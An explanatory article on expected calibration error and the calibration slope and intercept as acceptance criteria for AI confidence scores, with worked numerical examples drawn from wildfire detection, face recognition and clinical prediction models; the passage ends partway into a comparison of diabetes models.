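# Expected Calibration Error and Calibration Slope as Acceptance Criteria for AI Confidence Scores

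## What a confidence score promises the person who reads it

Many AI systems display a percentage beside each output. This confidence score is the system's estimate of the probability that the output is correct or that an event will occur. The person who sees the score, the operator, uses it to decide whether to accept, check or override the output. Testers most often use two statistics to judge whether such scores can be relied on. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the scores and the share of outputs that turn out correct. The calibration slope shows whether the scores are too extreme, meaning too close to 0 and 1, or not extreme enough. A buyer or regulator can set a limit on either statistic and reject a system that fails to meet it.

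Wildfire detection is a simple example of the operator's position. CONDOR is an AI model that spots smoke in pictures from ALERTCalifornia, a network of hilltop cameras at the University of California San Diego. According to *When the AI Sees Smoke*, ALERTCalifornia's guide for the network's software developers, a camera's arrow on the operator's map turns red and pulses when the model flags its pictures. The operator clicks a badge to go through the flagged frames. On a video clip, the model's confidence appears with the frame, as in "smoke 90%", and one more click aims the real camera at the spot. The operator can act on the 90% at once or take a moment to check. This choice is partly hypothetical because ALERTCalifornia's *Alert.CA.CONDOR* restricts the model to research and rules out safety-critical use.

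Cal Fire, the state fire agency, has used AI alerts from the same camera network in earnest since 2023. Its screen also shows a percentage for each suspected fire, according to Kauffman's *Artificial intelligence newest measure in California wildfire detection*. Morning fog or dust from trucks sometimes sets off a false alert. In roughly the first two months, the system alerted Cal Fire to 128 incidents before anyone had called 911, and 77 of them (60%) proved to be fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (2023). Suppose, for illustration, that all 128 alerts had carried a score of 90%. An operator who took that score at face value would have expected about 115 fires, whereas a score of 60% would have matched the actual count.

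### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence scores and observed frequencies. In symbols, a system is calibrated if

P(output correct | score = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

An explainer in ICLR Blogposts, the blog series of a machine learning conference, gives the example of ten outputs that all have a score of 0.7. The system is calibrated at that level if seven of them are correct, but not if only four are. Calibration is defined for groups of outputs. Inspecting a single smoke alert with a 90% score shows only whether there was a fire. Checking the score itself requires inspecting many alerts with that score and counting how many turn out to be fires.

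Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, regardless of their scores. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, whether or not the scores are calibrated. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. It ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation.

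These properties come apart easily. The table shows four invented systems, each of which has raised 100 smoke alerts.

| System | Scores on its 100 alerts | Real fires | Accuracy | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but underconfident | all 0.60 | 95 | 95% | no | 0.50 |
| Calibrated but inaccurate | all 0.60 | 60 | 60% | yes | 0.50 |
| Calibrated, with some discrimination | 50 at 0.90, 50 at 0.30 | 45 and 15 | 60% | yes | 0.81 |
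| Discriminating but uncalibrated | 60 at 0.52, 40 at 0.51 | 60 and 0 | 60% | no | 1.00 |

With the accurate but underconfident system, an operator sees 60% on every alert and probably checks them all, though 95 of the 100 are fires. The calibrated but inaccurate system also shows 60% on every alert. That figure is correct, but the operator can't use it to find the 40 false alarms. Once the scores split into 0.90 and 0.30, the operator can send a crew to the first group and turn the camera on the second. With the uncalibrated system that has perfect discrimination, an engineer who knew to draw the line between 0.51 and 0.52 could sort every alert correctly, but an operator who read those scores as probabilities would think each alert was about as likely to be a false alarm as a fire.

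Testers usually inspect calibration on a plot called a calibration curve, or in some papers a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis is the confidence score, and the vertical axis is the observed frequency of correct outputs among test cases with about that score. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, meaning the scores are higher than the observed frequencies. For example, 77 fires from 128 alerts at 0.90 is an observed frequency of about 0.60, which would lie well below the diagonal. Points above the diagonal indicate underconfidence. The accurate but underconfident system has only one point, at a score of 0.60 and an observed frequency of 0.95.

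### Calibrated scores and calibrated trust

Researchers who study how people work with machines use the word "calibration" differently. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined it as the correspondence between a person's trust in an automated system and the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Calibration in this sense depends on both the person and the system, so nobody can compute it from the system's scores alone. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) narrows the definition to a particular user in a particular scenario. Under that definition, one operator's trust in a system can be calibrated while a colleague trusts the same system too much.

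Scores and an operator's trust in them can each be well calibrated without the other. If an operator has learned from experience that "90%" on this screen means a fire about six times in ten, their trust is well calibrated even though the scores are not. Even perfectly calibrated scores don't help an operator who never looks at them.

Lee and See distinguish trust that stays at one level for a whole system from trust that follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment, which they call high temporal specificity. A score beside every output is meant to make the second kind possible. If the scores match how often the outputs are right, and the operator believes each score, then the operator's trust rises and falls with the actual chance that the output is right.

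Lee and See insist that trust is an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of reliance. A person short of time, for example, may not use a system they trust. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse, and many later studies keep those words. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, connect these terms to trust by stating that neither misuse nor disuse occurs when trust is calibrated.

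A lawsuit from Reno, Nevada, describes a stark case of over-reliance, if the plaintiff's account is right. In September 2023, guards at the Peppermill casino handcuffed Jason Killinger, a truck driver, because face recognition software had matched him to a man the casino had banned. According to *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2025), filed by Killinger's lawyer, the guards told a police officer that the software had found a 100 percent match. The officer had Killinger's driving licence, and a records check showed that it was valid. He told his supervisor that Killinger might be telling the truth, "which I doubt because their software is pretty cool", and arrested him. Fingerprints taken at the jail confirmed the name on the licence. On the body-camera footage, which Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* also quotes, the officer had correctly suggested that Killinger might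 have a doppelgänger.

Face recognition software ordinarily scores how similar two pictures are, not how probable it is that they show the same person. The "100 percent" was therefore probably not a confidence score in the strict sense, though the officer treated it as one. In Salon's *AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026), researchers on police use of AI see the same problem in other mistaken stops and arrests, where people acted as if a system's probability were a certainty.

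Under-reliance gets less press. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of under-reliance to false alarms, which they trace to designers who forget how rare the target event is. The wildfire cameras are an example. According to Kauffman, there are more than 1,000, and each scans its surroundings every two minutes, which makes at least 720,000 scans a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one scan in 100,000 would still raise about seven false alarms a day, quite possibly more than the number of real fires, and operators who see mostly false alarms learn to dismiss them.

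### Why testers want one number

An acceptance criterion is a limit, fixed before testing, that a system must meet before anyone approves, buys or deploys it. Military testers have particular reason to care how much trust meeting that limit justifies. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, recall that American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three aircrew. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagement, but their training had taught them to trust the system and not to question it. Razin and Alexander conclude that testers should aim for trust that matches the system's trustworthiness, and warn that vendors have an interest in getting as much trust as they can.

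That warning is a good part of the case for using a number. A calibration curve holds more information than any single statistic, but two people can look at the same curve and disagree about whether it is close enough to the diagonal, and the vendor has a stake in the answer. A limit such as "ECE no greater than 0.05" avoids that argument. The buyer can write it into a contract before seeing any results, apply it to rival products, and repeat the test after a software update. Ease of use is another advantage. After listing complaints against ECE, ICLR Blogposts raises the possibility that the measure is still used because it is simple, intuitive and good enough for most purposes.

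Razin and Alexander point out that a regulator who approves a system and an operator who uses it need different evidence. A calibration limit is also attractive because it seems to provide evidence for both, giving the regulator a pass mark and the operator a percentage that can be taken literally.

### The argument from a passed test to reliance

Using a calibration limit in this way rests on an argument with four premises.

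1. Operators act on the displayed number. At 95% they tend to accept and at 55% they tend to check, and if the display changed, what they do would change with it.

2. Operators decide better when the displayed number matches the true frequency. A little arithmetic supports this. Let a check cost k and settle the matter for certain, let accepting a wrong output cost L, and let p be the true frequency of correct outputs at a given score. Accepting without a check costs (1 − p)L on average, so it is the cheaper course whenever p is greater than 1 − k/L. If a check costs 1 and a wasted dispatch costs 10, the dividing line is 0.9. An operator who sees 0.95 where the true frequency is 0.60 will accept, at an average cost of 4, when a check would have cost 1. The reverse error is cheaper but still an error: an operator who sees 0.60 where the truth is 0.95 pays 1 for each check, when accepting would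 have cost 0.5 on average.

3. An ECE and a calibration slope within set limits show that the displayed number does match the true frequency. The true frequency belongs to the whole population of cases that the system might meet, and a tester has only a sample of them. The premise is that these two statistics, computed on the sample, are enough to establish the match.

4. What held in the test holds in use. The agreement between score and frequency that the tester found carries over to the cases, places and seasons in which operators work with the system, and it lasts for as long as they do.

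Operators may rely on the confidence displayed by a system that passes. An operator who accepts every alert at 90% should still expect one in ten to be wrong, and has allowed for those errors in setting the threshold for sending a crew. If that threshold is 85%, the operator may send a crew on "smoke 90%" without first turning the camera.

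## How expected calibration error is computed

A buyer who sets a limit on expected calibration error wants to know how far the displayed scores are from the true frequencies, on average, over every case the system might meet. This quantity is the true calibration error. If S is the system's score for an output, then

true calibration error = E | P(output correct | S) − S |.

P(output correct | S) is the share of outputs with score S that are correct. Subtracting S gives the gap at that score. The bars take the absolute value, so scores that are too high and scores that are too low both add to the error. E averages the gaps over all outputs, so common scores count for more than rare ones. Suppose a system gives 70% of its outputs a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.6, and the true frequencies of correct outputs are 0.8 and 0.65, respectively. Its true calibration error is 0.7 × 0.10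 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.085.

No test can measure this number exactly. Most systems score on a continuous scale, so 1,000 test cases may have 1,000 different scores, with a single outcome for each. Averaging the errors of individual cases would not measure calibration. A case with a score of 0.7 has an error of either 0.3 or 0.7, as Lane points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), so even a perfectly calibrated system that always gave that score would have an average error of 0.42. Testers therefore group cases with similar scores and compare the average score with the average outcome in each group.

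### From test cases to a single number

The usual estimate, binned ECE, takes five steps.

1. For each test case, record the score and whether the output was correct.
2. Sort the cases into bins by score, for example 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on.
3. In each bin, compute the mean score and the accuracy.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two and multiply it by the bin's share of all cases.
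5. Add up the results.

With N cases in total and n_b of them in bin b, the formula is

binned ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − mean score_b |.

On a calibration curve, the binned sum is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases behind each point. The name "expected calibration error" has two meanings. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses it for the binned sum, which is the only one of the two that a test report can contain. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for the population quantity and treats the binned sum as an estimate of it.

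The table shows the calculation for an invented test of 1,000 cases. All the scores lie between 0.5 and 1, as they would if the system chose between two answers and displayed its confidence in its choice.

| Score range | Cases | Mean score | Correct outputs | Accuracy | Mean score minus accuracy | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 58 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 150 | 0.65 | 96 | 0.64 | +0.01 | 0.0015 |
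| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 140 | 0.70 | +0.05 | 0.0100 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 250 | 0.85 | 200 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 300 | 0.95 | 264 | 0.88 | +0.07 | 0.0210 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.80 | 758 | 0.758 | | **0.0480** |

The ECE is 0.048, so the scores are off by 4.8 percentage points on average, and the system would narrowly pass a limit of 0.05. It is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others. Almost half of the ECE comes from the top bin, which contains the outputs an operator is most likely to accept without checking. At the costs assumed earlier, 1 for a check and 10 for accepting a wrong output, an operator who trusts the scores will accept all 300 of these outputs at an average cost of 1.2 each.

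The sum is easier to do with counts of outputs. Multiplying each bin's mean score by its number of outputs gives the expected number of correct outputs: 55, 97.5, 150, 212.5 and 285. These differ from the actual counts by 3, 1.5, 10, 12.5 and 21, which add up to 48 outputs in 1,000.

A much larger ECE comes from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model solved nine of the 87 problems that remained after an audit removed entries that were already solved or badly stated.

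| Score range | Problems | Mean score | Solved | Share solved | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.513. Because the model was overconfident in every bin, this equals its average confidence minus its overall accuracy. Its probabilities sum to 53.67 expected solutions across the 87 problems, but it found only 9, and (53.67 − 9) / 87 = 0.513. The top bin has the widest gap but contributes the least to the ECE because it contains only one problem.

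### What the tester has to decide

Two testers can apply the formula to the same 1,000 cases and report different results because it leaves several choices open, most obviously the number of bins. In the invented test, the system is overconfident in one of the two lowest bins and underconfident in the other. If the tester merges them, the new bin has 250 cases, with 152.5 correct outputs expected from the scores and 154 observed. The separate bins had gaps of 3 and 1.5 outputs, but the merged bin has a gap of only 1.5, so the ECE falls from 0.048 to 0.045 although no score or outcome has changed. Merging the two highest bins would not change the ECE, since the system is overconfident in both. With all 1,000 cases in one bin, the ECE is 0.042, the difference between the mean score and the overall accuracy.

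The effect can be far larger. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores half of its cases 0.25 and the other half 0.75, when the true frequency is 0.5 in both halves. Its true calibration error is 0.25. If all the cases are put in a single bin, the mean score and the accuracy are both 0.5, so the computed error is 0, and testing more cases wouldn't correct it.

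Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, in the whole population, grouping scores into bins can lower the calibration error but never raise it. For a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE on a test sample either. Changing from 10 equal bins to 15 can raise or lower it, because the 15 bins aren't subdivisions of the 10.

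Very narrow bins are also a problem, because each contains so few cases that chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, describes the same trade-off for a related measure used on forecasts of continuous quantities, and recommends the finest bins that still leave the test enough power to detect an error.

Researchers have not settled on a standard number of bins. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), which gave ECE its name, used 10, and Guo and colleagues used 15. In recent work on language models, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) used 10, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used 5 for 200 predictions.

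Smaller rules also need to be written down, such as how to treat scores on bin boundaries and answers with no usable score. A score of exactly 0.6 belongs to the lower bin under the convention of Guo and colleagues and to the upper bin in the study by Khaitan and colleagues, which matters for a system that often gives round numbers. Some language models fail to give a usable score for some answers. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* counts those answers towards accuracy but leaves them out of the ECE, so a system could improve its ECE by giving no score on its hardest cases.

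A tester can also choose between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of cases. Neural networks tend to give high scores, so with equal-width bins, most cases fall at the top of the range. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019), one or two bins typically contribute most of the ECE as a result. Equal-count bins divide the evidence more evenly. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) uses 15 of them. Other researchers fix the number of cases per bin, so a larger test has more bins. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on training image classifiers, uses 100 cases per bin, and *AssertBench* (2025), a test of language models, uses 50.

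Five equal-count bins in the invented test would have 200 cases each. The lowest would combine all 100 cases from the underconfident bin with 100 from the overconfident bin next to it, so some of the error would probably cancel. Nixon and colleagues still recommend equal-count bins, because these made their rankings of recalibration methods less sensitive to the number of bins. The drawback for a buyer is that the bin edges depend on each system's scores, so rival products get different bins.

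The gaps can be averaged as absolute values or as squares. *AugMix* and *AssertBench* square each gap, average the squares with the usual weights and take the square root of the result. This root-mean-square version gives large gaps more influence, and it is never lower than the absolute version for the same bins. In the invented test, the weighted average of the squares is 0.0027, and its square root is 0.052. With a limit of 0.05, the system therefore fails on squared gaps, although it passes on absolute ones. A contract that limits "calibration error" without giving a formula is open to dispute, because Kumar and colleagues call the squared version the most commonly used, while Nixon and colleagues, in the same year, call ECE the most popular. Naeini and colleagues also proposed reporting only the largest gap, the maximum calibration error, which is 0.07 here.

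Finally, the tester must decide which scores to count. A system that chooses among many classes computes a probability for each, and Guo and colleagues use only the highest, which is the probability of the system's answer. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a medical system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive one and a 40% chance of various other conditions. A doctor would want the 10% to be right, but a test of top predictions leaves it out. The tester can instead compute the error separately for each class and average the results. Calzone, a software package for testing medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in May 2026, can assess either the top prediction or each class against all the rest.

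The two methods can give very different figures. For one ImageNet classifier, Nixon and colleagues report an ECE of 0.067 with all classes pooled and 0.224 with classes kept separate. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and dividing the test cases among them leaves few in each bin.

The choice of which probability to score affects the ECE even for a smoke detector with only two answers. Suppose the detector gives half of its pictures an 80% chance of smoke, when the true frequency is 90%, and the other half a 20% chance, when the true frequency is 30%. It understates the chance of smoke by ten percentage points in both halves, so an ECE computed on the probability of smoke is 0.10. An ECE computed only on the detector's confidence in its favoured answer is zero. "Smoke" is right 90% of the time and "no smoke" 70% of the time, but both have a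 confidence of 80%, so they share a bin in which the average accuracy is also 80%. If operators act on the probability of smoke, the test should use that probability.

### Where the measure came from

ECE comes from forecast verification, the branch of meteorology that checks forecasts against what happened. Since 1950 forecasters have used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. The meteorologist Allan Murphy later split this score into three parts. One of them, reliability, is the weighted average of the squared gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies, which is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. Lane explains that the split suited human forecasters because they tend to use round figures such as 10% or 20%, so many forecasts share exactly the same value. An algorithm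 seldom gives the same score twice, so its testers need to group scores into bins.

Machine learning researchers usually cite *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters*, a 1983 paper by the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, for the calibration curve. Naeini and colleagues summarized the curve as a single number, ECE, in a 2015 paper about recalibrating yes-or-no predictions. One of their simulations shows why they wanted a separate measure. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, classified 99% of the test cases correctly and separated the two classes perfectly, yet its ECE was 0.14.

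Guo and colleagues popularized the measure two years later by applying it to the neural networks of the time. Their best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. LeNet, an old 5-layer network, classified 55% of the test pictures correctly and had an ECE of 4.85%. ResNet, a newer 110-layer network, classified 72% correctly, but its ECE was 16.53% because its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Across their image and text collections, ECE was typically between 4% and 10% before recalibration, though it was below 1% on two of them.

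In Guo and colleagues' experiments, calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider. It also got worse with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They suggest a plausible mechanism but don't claim to have proved it. Training rewards a network for putting high probability on the right answer, so even when it classifies nearly all of its training pictures correctly, it can still improve its score by becoming more confident. That confidence carries over to new pictures that it gets wrong. They also found that temperature scaling, a recalibration method with a single adjustable number, cut ResNet's ECE to 1.26%.

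These figures describe networks from 2017, and later systems don't all follow the pattern. Many language models are still overconfident. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, almost all the models had their largest gaps at the two highest confidence levels, although GPT-5.2's gap at the highest level was only 0.008. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compares 15 language models by Brier score on 200 questions, finds that newer models are not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated.

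Hekler and colleagues found that several recent image classifiers were instead underconfident on pictures like those they had trained on. ConvNeXt, for example, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet pictures and had an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt would have the same ECE if it were overconfident by the same amount, so a buyer who saw only the ECE couldn't tell whether to expect overconfidence or underconfidence.

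## How the calibration slope and intercept are computed

Medical statisticians usually summarise calibration with two numbers, the calibration slope and the calibration intercept. Unlike ECE, these show the direction of the error and don't require bins. The intercept shows whether the scores are too high or too low on average.

### Log odds and the recalibration model

Testers fit both numbers on the scale of log odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 has odds of 3: three correct outputs for each wrong one. The log odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds:

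logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, 0.75 has 1.10 and 0.9 has 2.20. Probabilities below 0.5 mirror these, with −1.10 for 0.25 and −2.20 for 0.1. The same change in probability changes the log odds more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20, but going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75. A straight line on the log odds scale always converts back to probabilities between 0 and 1, while a straight line on the probability scale can fall outside that range.

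The statistician David Cox proposed the model in 1958:

logit P(output correct | score) = a + b · logit(score).

The tester fits this equation by logistic regression, which finds the values of a and b that make the observed outcomes most probable. The calibration slope is b. If a is 0 and b is 1, the frequency of correct outputs equals the score.

Suppose that a is 0 and b is 0.5. The scores are then too extreme, and their log odds must be halved to match the outcomes. Outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct 75% of the time, and outputs with a score of 0.1 are correct 25% of the time. If b is 2 instead, the scores are too close to 0.5. Outputs with a score of 0.75 are correct 90% of the time, and outputs with a score of 0.25 are correct 10% of the time. A slope of 0 would mean that the scores had no relation to the outcomes.

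Slopes below 1 are more common than slopes above 1 because of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data and makes predictions that are too extreme. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated patients with known true risks. A model trained on 100 of these patients had a slope of 0.80 on 10,000 new ones, while the same kind of model trained on 10,000 patients had a slope of 1.00.

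The calibration intercept comes from a separate regression in which the tester holds b at 1 and fits only a. If the intercept is below 0, the scores are too high on average, and if it is above 0, they are too low. The value of a from the first regression is the log odds of a correct output at a score of 0.5, where logit(score) is 0, so it changes with the slope and can't be interpreted the same way.

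### The slope and intercept of the example

The invented test of 1,000 cases, which had an ECE of 0.048, illustrates both calculations. For simplicity, each case here has the mean score of its bin, but a real test would use each case's own score.

| Score | Log odds of score | Accuracy | Log odds of accuracy | Difference in log odds | Accuracy on fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
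| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 | +0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 1.39 | +0.35 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.88 | 1.99 | +0.95 | 0.89 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the log odds of the scores rise by 2.74, while the log odds of the accuracies rise by only 1.67, or 61% as much. The regression uses all five rows, weighted by the information they hold, and gives a slope of about 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.79. The interval is well below 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the low slope. The fitted line crosses the diagonal at a score of about 0.63. Scores below that point are slightly too low, and scores above it are increasingly too high.

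With the slope held at 1, the intercept is about −0.28 (interval about −0.43 to −0.12). Since e^−0.28 is about 0.76, the odds of a correct output are on average about three quarters of what the scores imply. The first regression gave a = +0.20. A tester who reported that figure as the calibration intercept would conclude that the scores are too low on average, when they are too high.

### Why a low ECE can accompany a poor slope

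This system would pass a limit of 0.05 on ECE, yet its slope is far from 1. ECE measures gaps in percentage points, so a five-point gap counts the same anywhere on the scale. In log odds, the five-point gap at a score of 0.75 is 0.25, and the five-point gap at 0.85 is 0.35. The seven-point gap at a score of 0.95 is 0.95 in log odds, nearly four times the gap at 0.75.

Whether that extra weight is appropriate depends on what the operator does with high scores. An operator who accepts all 300 outputs scored 0.95 will get 36 errors instead of the expected 15. The same gap would matter much less to an operator who checks every output scored below 0.99.

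The slope also depends on which bins the gaps fall in. Here the scores run from three points too low in the lowest bin to seven points too high in the highest, so they cover a wider range than the accuracies. Shuffling the gaps among bins of equal size would not change the ECE.

The documentation for CalibrationCurves, an R package, contains a similar case. A model trained on 1,000 cases from the package's simulated data is tested on 500 new cases from the same source. The slope is 0.82 (interval 0.67 to 0.98), although the average gap between the scores and a smoothed calibration curve is only 0.047.

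The disagreement can also go the other way, with an ideal slope and a high ECE. Suppose a system gives equal numbers of outputs scores of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, but the true frequencies are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. At each score, the true odds are a third of the odds the score implies, so the slope is exactly 1. The intercept is −1.10, the logarithm of one third, and the ECE is 0.22.

### Another statistic with the same name

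Some AI documents use "calibration slope" for the slope of a straight line fitted to the points of a calibration curve, on the probability scale. In the example, an ordinary least-squares line through the five points has a slope of 0.76, or 0.78 if each point is weighted by its number of cases. The logistic slope for the same data is 0.63. If a contract required a "calibration slope" of at least 0.7, the system would therefore pass only under the straight-line definition.

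The slope of the straight line and the slope from the logistic regression are easy to confuse because both are 1 for a perfectly calibrated system. They differ most when many scores are close to 0 or 1, where a small difference in probability becomes a large difference in log odds. The straight line also depends on how the scores are binned, whereas the logistic regression uses individual cases.

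According to a worked example from the University of Freiburg, a slope of 1 can be expected only if both sides of the regression are on the same scale. If the tester in the example put the raw scores into the logistic regression instead of their log odds, the coefficient would be about 4.2, and comparing it with 1 would be meaningless.

### What a slope of 1 leaves open

Stevens and Poppe (2019), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, argue that the calibration slope alone does not measure calibration, despite its name, and would prefer to call it "the Cox slope". Cox's 1958 paper called the slope a measure of "spread" and never used the word "calibration".

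Stevens and Poppe's clearest demonstration uses a published equation that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure at the clinic and at home. On one set of patients, the slope was 1.015. They then added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The new predictions were too high for every patient, by 4 to 60 mm Hg, but the slope was still 1.015. Because blood pressure is continuous, this slope comes from fitting a straight line to the data. With log odds, adding a constant to every prediction also changes the intercept but not the slope.

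A model can have a slope close to 1 and still give probabilities that are too low. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. The slope was 0.93 (interval 0.83 to 1.05), but the intercept was 0.81, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than the scores implied. With a slope of exactly 1, an intercept of 0.81 would mean that women with a score of 5% had a risk of about 11%. Doctors often use 10% as the threshold for advanced surgery, so they would choose the lesser operation for these women even though their risk was above the threshold.

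Stevens and Poppe also looked at 33 medical papers from 2016 and 2017 that reported the slope. Twenty-five explicitly treated it as a measure of calibration, and seventeen gave no other measure of calibration.

They also link the slope to discrimination. In 12 tests of a prediction rule for deep-vein thrombosis, each on a different dataset, the slope had a correlation of 0.95 with discrimination and almost none with whether the scores were too high or too low on average. When the rule's inputs separate a new group of patients less well than the original group, its scores are also too spread out for the new group, so discrimination and slope fall together. The correlation is strong evidence about one rule across different groups of patients, but it doesn't show that the slope measures discrimination in general. Halving the log odds of every score would double the slope but leave discrimination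 unchanged, because the scores would stay in the same order.

### Four levels of calibration

Reporting the intercept alongside the slope shows when scores are all too high or all too low, but not when the calibration curve bends. Van Calster and colleagues defined four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What it requires | How testers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score equals the overall frequency | Intercept of 0 |
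| Weak | The scores are also neither too extreme nor too timid | Intercept of 0 and slope of 1 |
| Moderate | At every score, the observed frequency equals the score | Calibration curve |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of the model's inputs | Seldom possible in practice |

Moderate calibration is the ordinary definition of calibration and is equivalent to a true calibration error of zero. A perfect slope and intercept establish only weak calibration, because the model fitted to compute them has just two parameters and can shift or stretch the curve but cannot fit a bend in it.

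Suppose a system gives 100 outputs a score of 0.2, 100 a score of 0.5 and 100 a score of 0.8, and 30, 30 and 90 of them, respectively, are correct. The scores add up to 150 expected correct outputs, which matches the actual total. The scores of the outer groups are each ten points too low, but these errors cancel in the slope calculation because the two groups are equally far from the middle. The regression therefore gives a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of exactly 0, even though outputs with a score of 0.5 are correct only 30% of the time and the ECE is 0.13.

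Such bends arise when a model misses something important about how its inputs relate to the outcome. In one of Van Calster and colleagues' simulations, the risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, but the model used the marker itself. On the training data, the slope and intercept were perfect, but a smoothed calibration curve was visibly off the diagonal. Standard fitting methods for logistic regression guarantee a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on the training data, however poor the model is, so those values are informative only on new cases.

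Testers can use a single significance test to check whether the slope differs from 1 or the intercept differs from 0. In *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023) found in simulations that this test could easily miss miscalibration when the calibration curve was bent. When the miscalibration was purely a shift or stretch in log odds, the test detected it more often than the alternatives they tried.

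The step from weak to moderate calibration matters for decisions. Van Calster and colleagues proved that acting on a moderately calibrated model is never worse, on average, than treating everybody alike. If every score matches its frequency, an operator who follows the cost rule chooses the option with the lower expected cost at each score, so always accepting or always checking cannot do better on average.

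Weak calibration does not guarantee this. Suppose that in the 300-case test a check costs 7.5 and accepting a wrong output costs 10, so the threshold for accepting an output is a score of 0.25. The operator checks the outputs that score 0.2 and accepts the rest, at an average cost of 5.17. Accepting every output would have cost 5.00 on average, so the operator would have done better to ignore the scores, even though their calibration slope and intercept are perfect.

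Strong calibration would require a model's probabilities to be right for every type of case it can distinguish, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unrealistic. They recommend aiming for moderate calibration and reporting a calibration curve along with the slope and intercept. They suggest at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for the curve, compared with 100 of each for the slope and intercept.

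### Seven models on one set of patients

In *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, Lynam, Dennis and colleagues (2020) compared seven models that estimate the probability that an adult with diabetes has type 1 rather than type 2. They trained all seven on the same 960 patients from Exeter and tested them on 504 from the Oxford area, of whom 105 had type 1.

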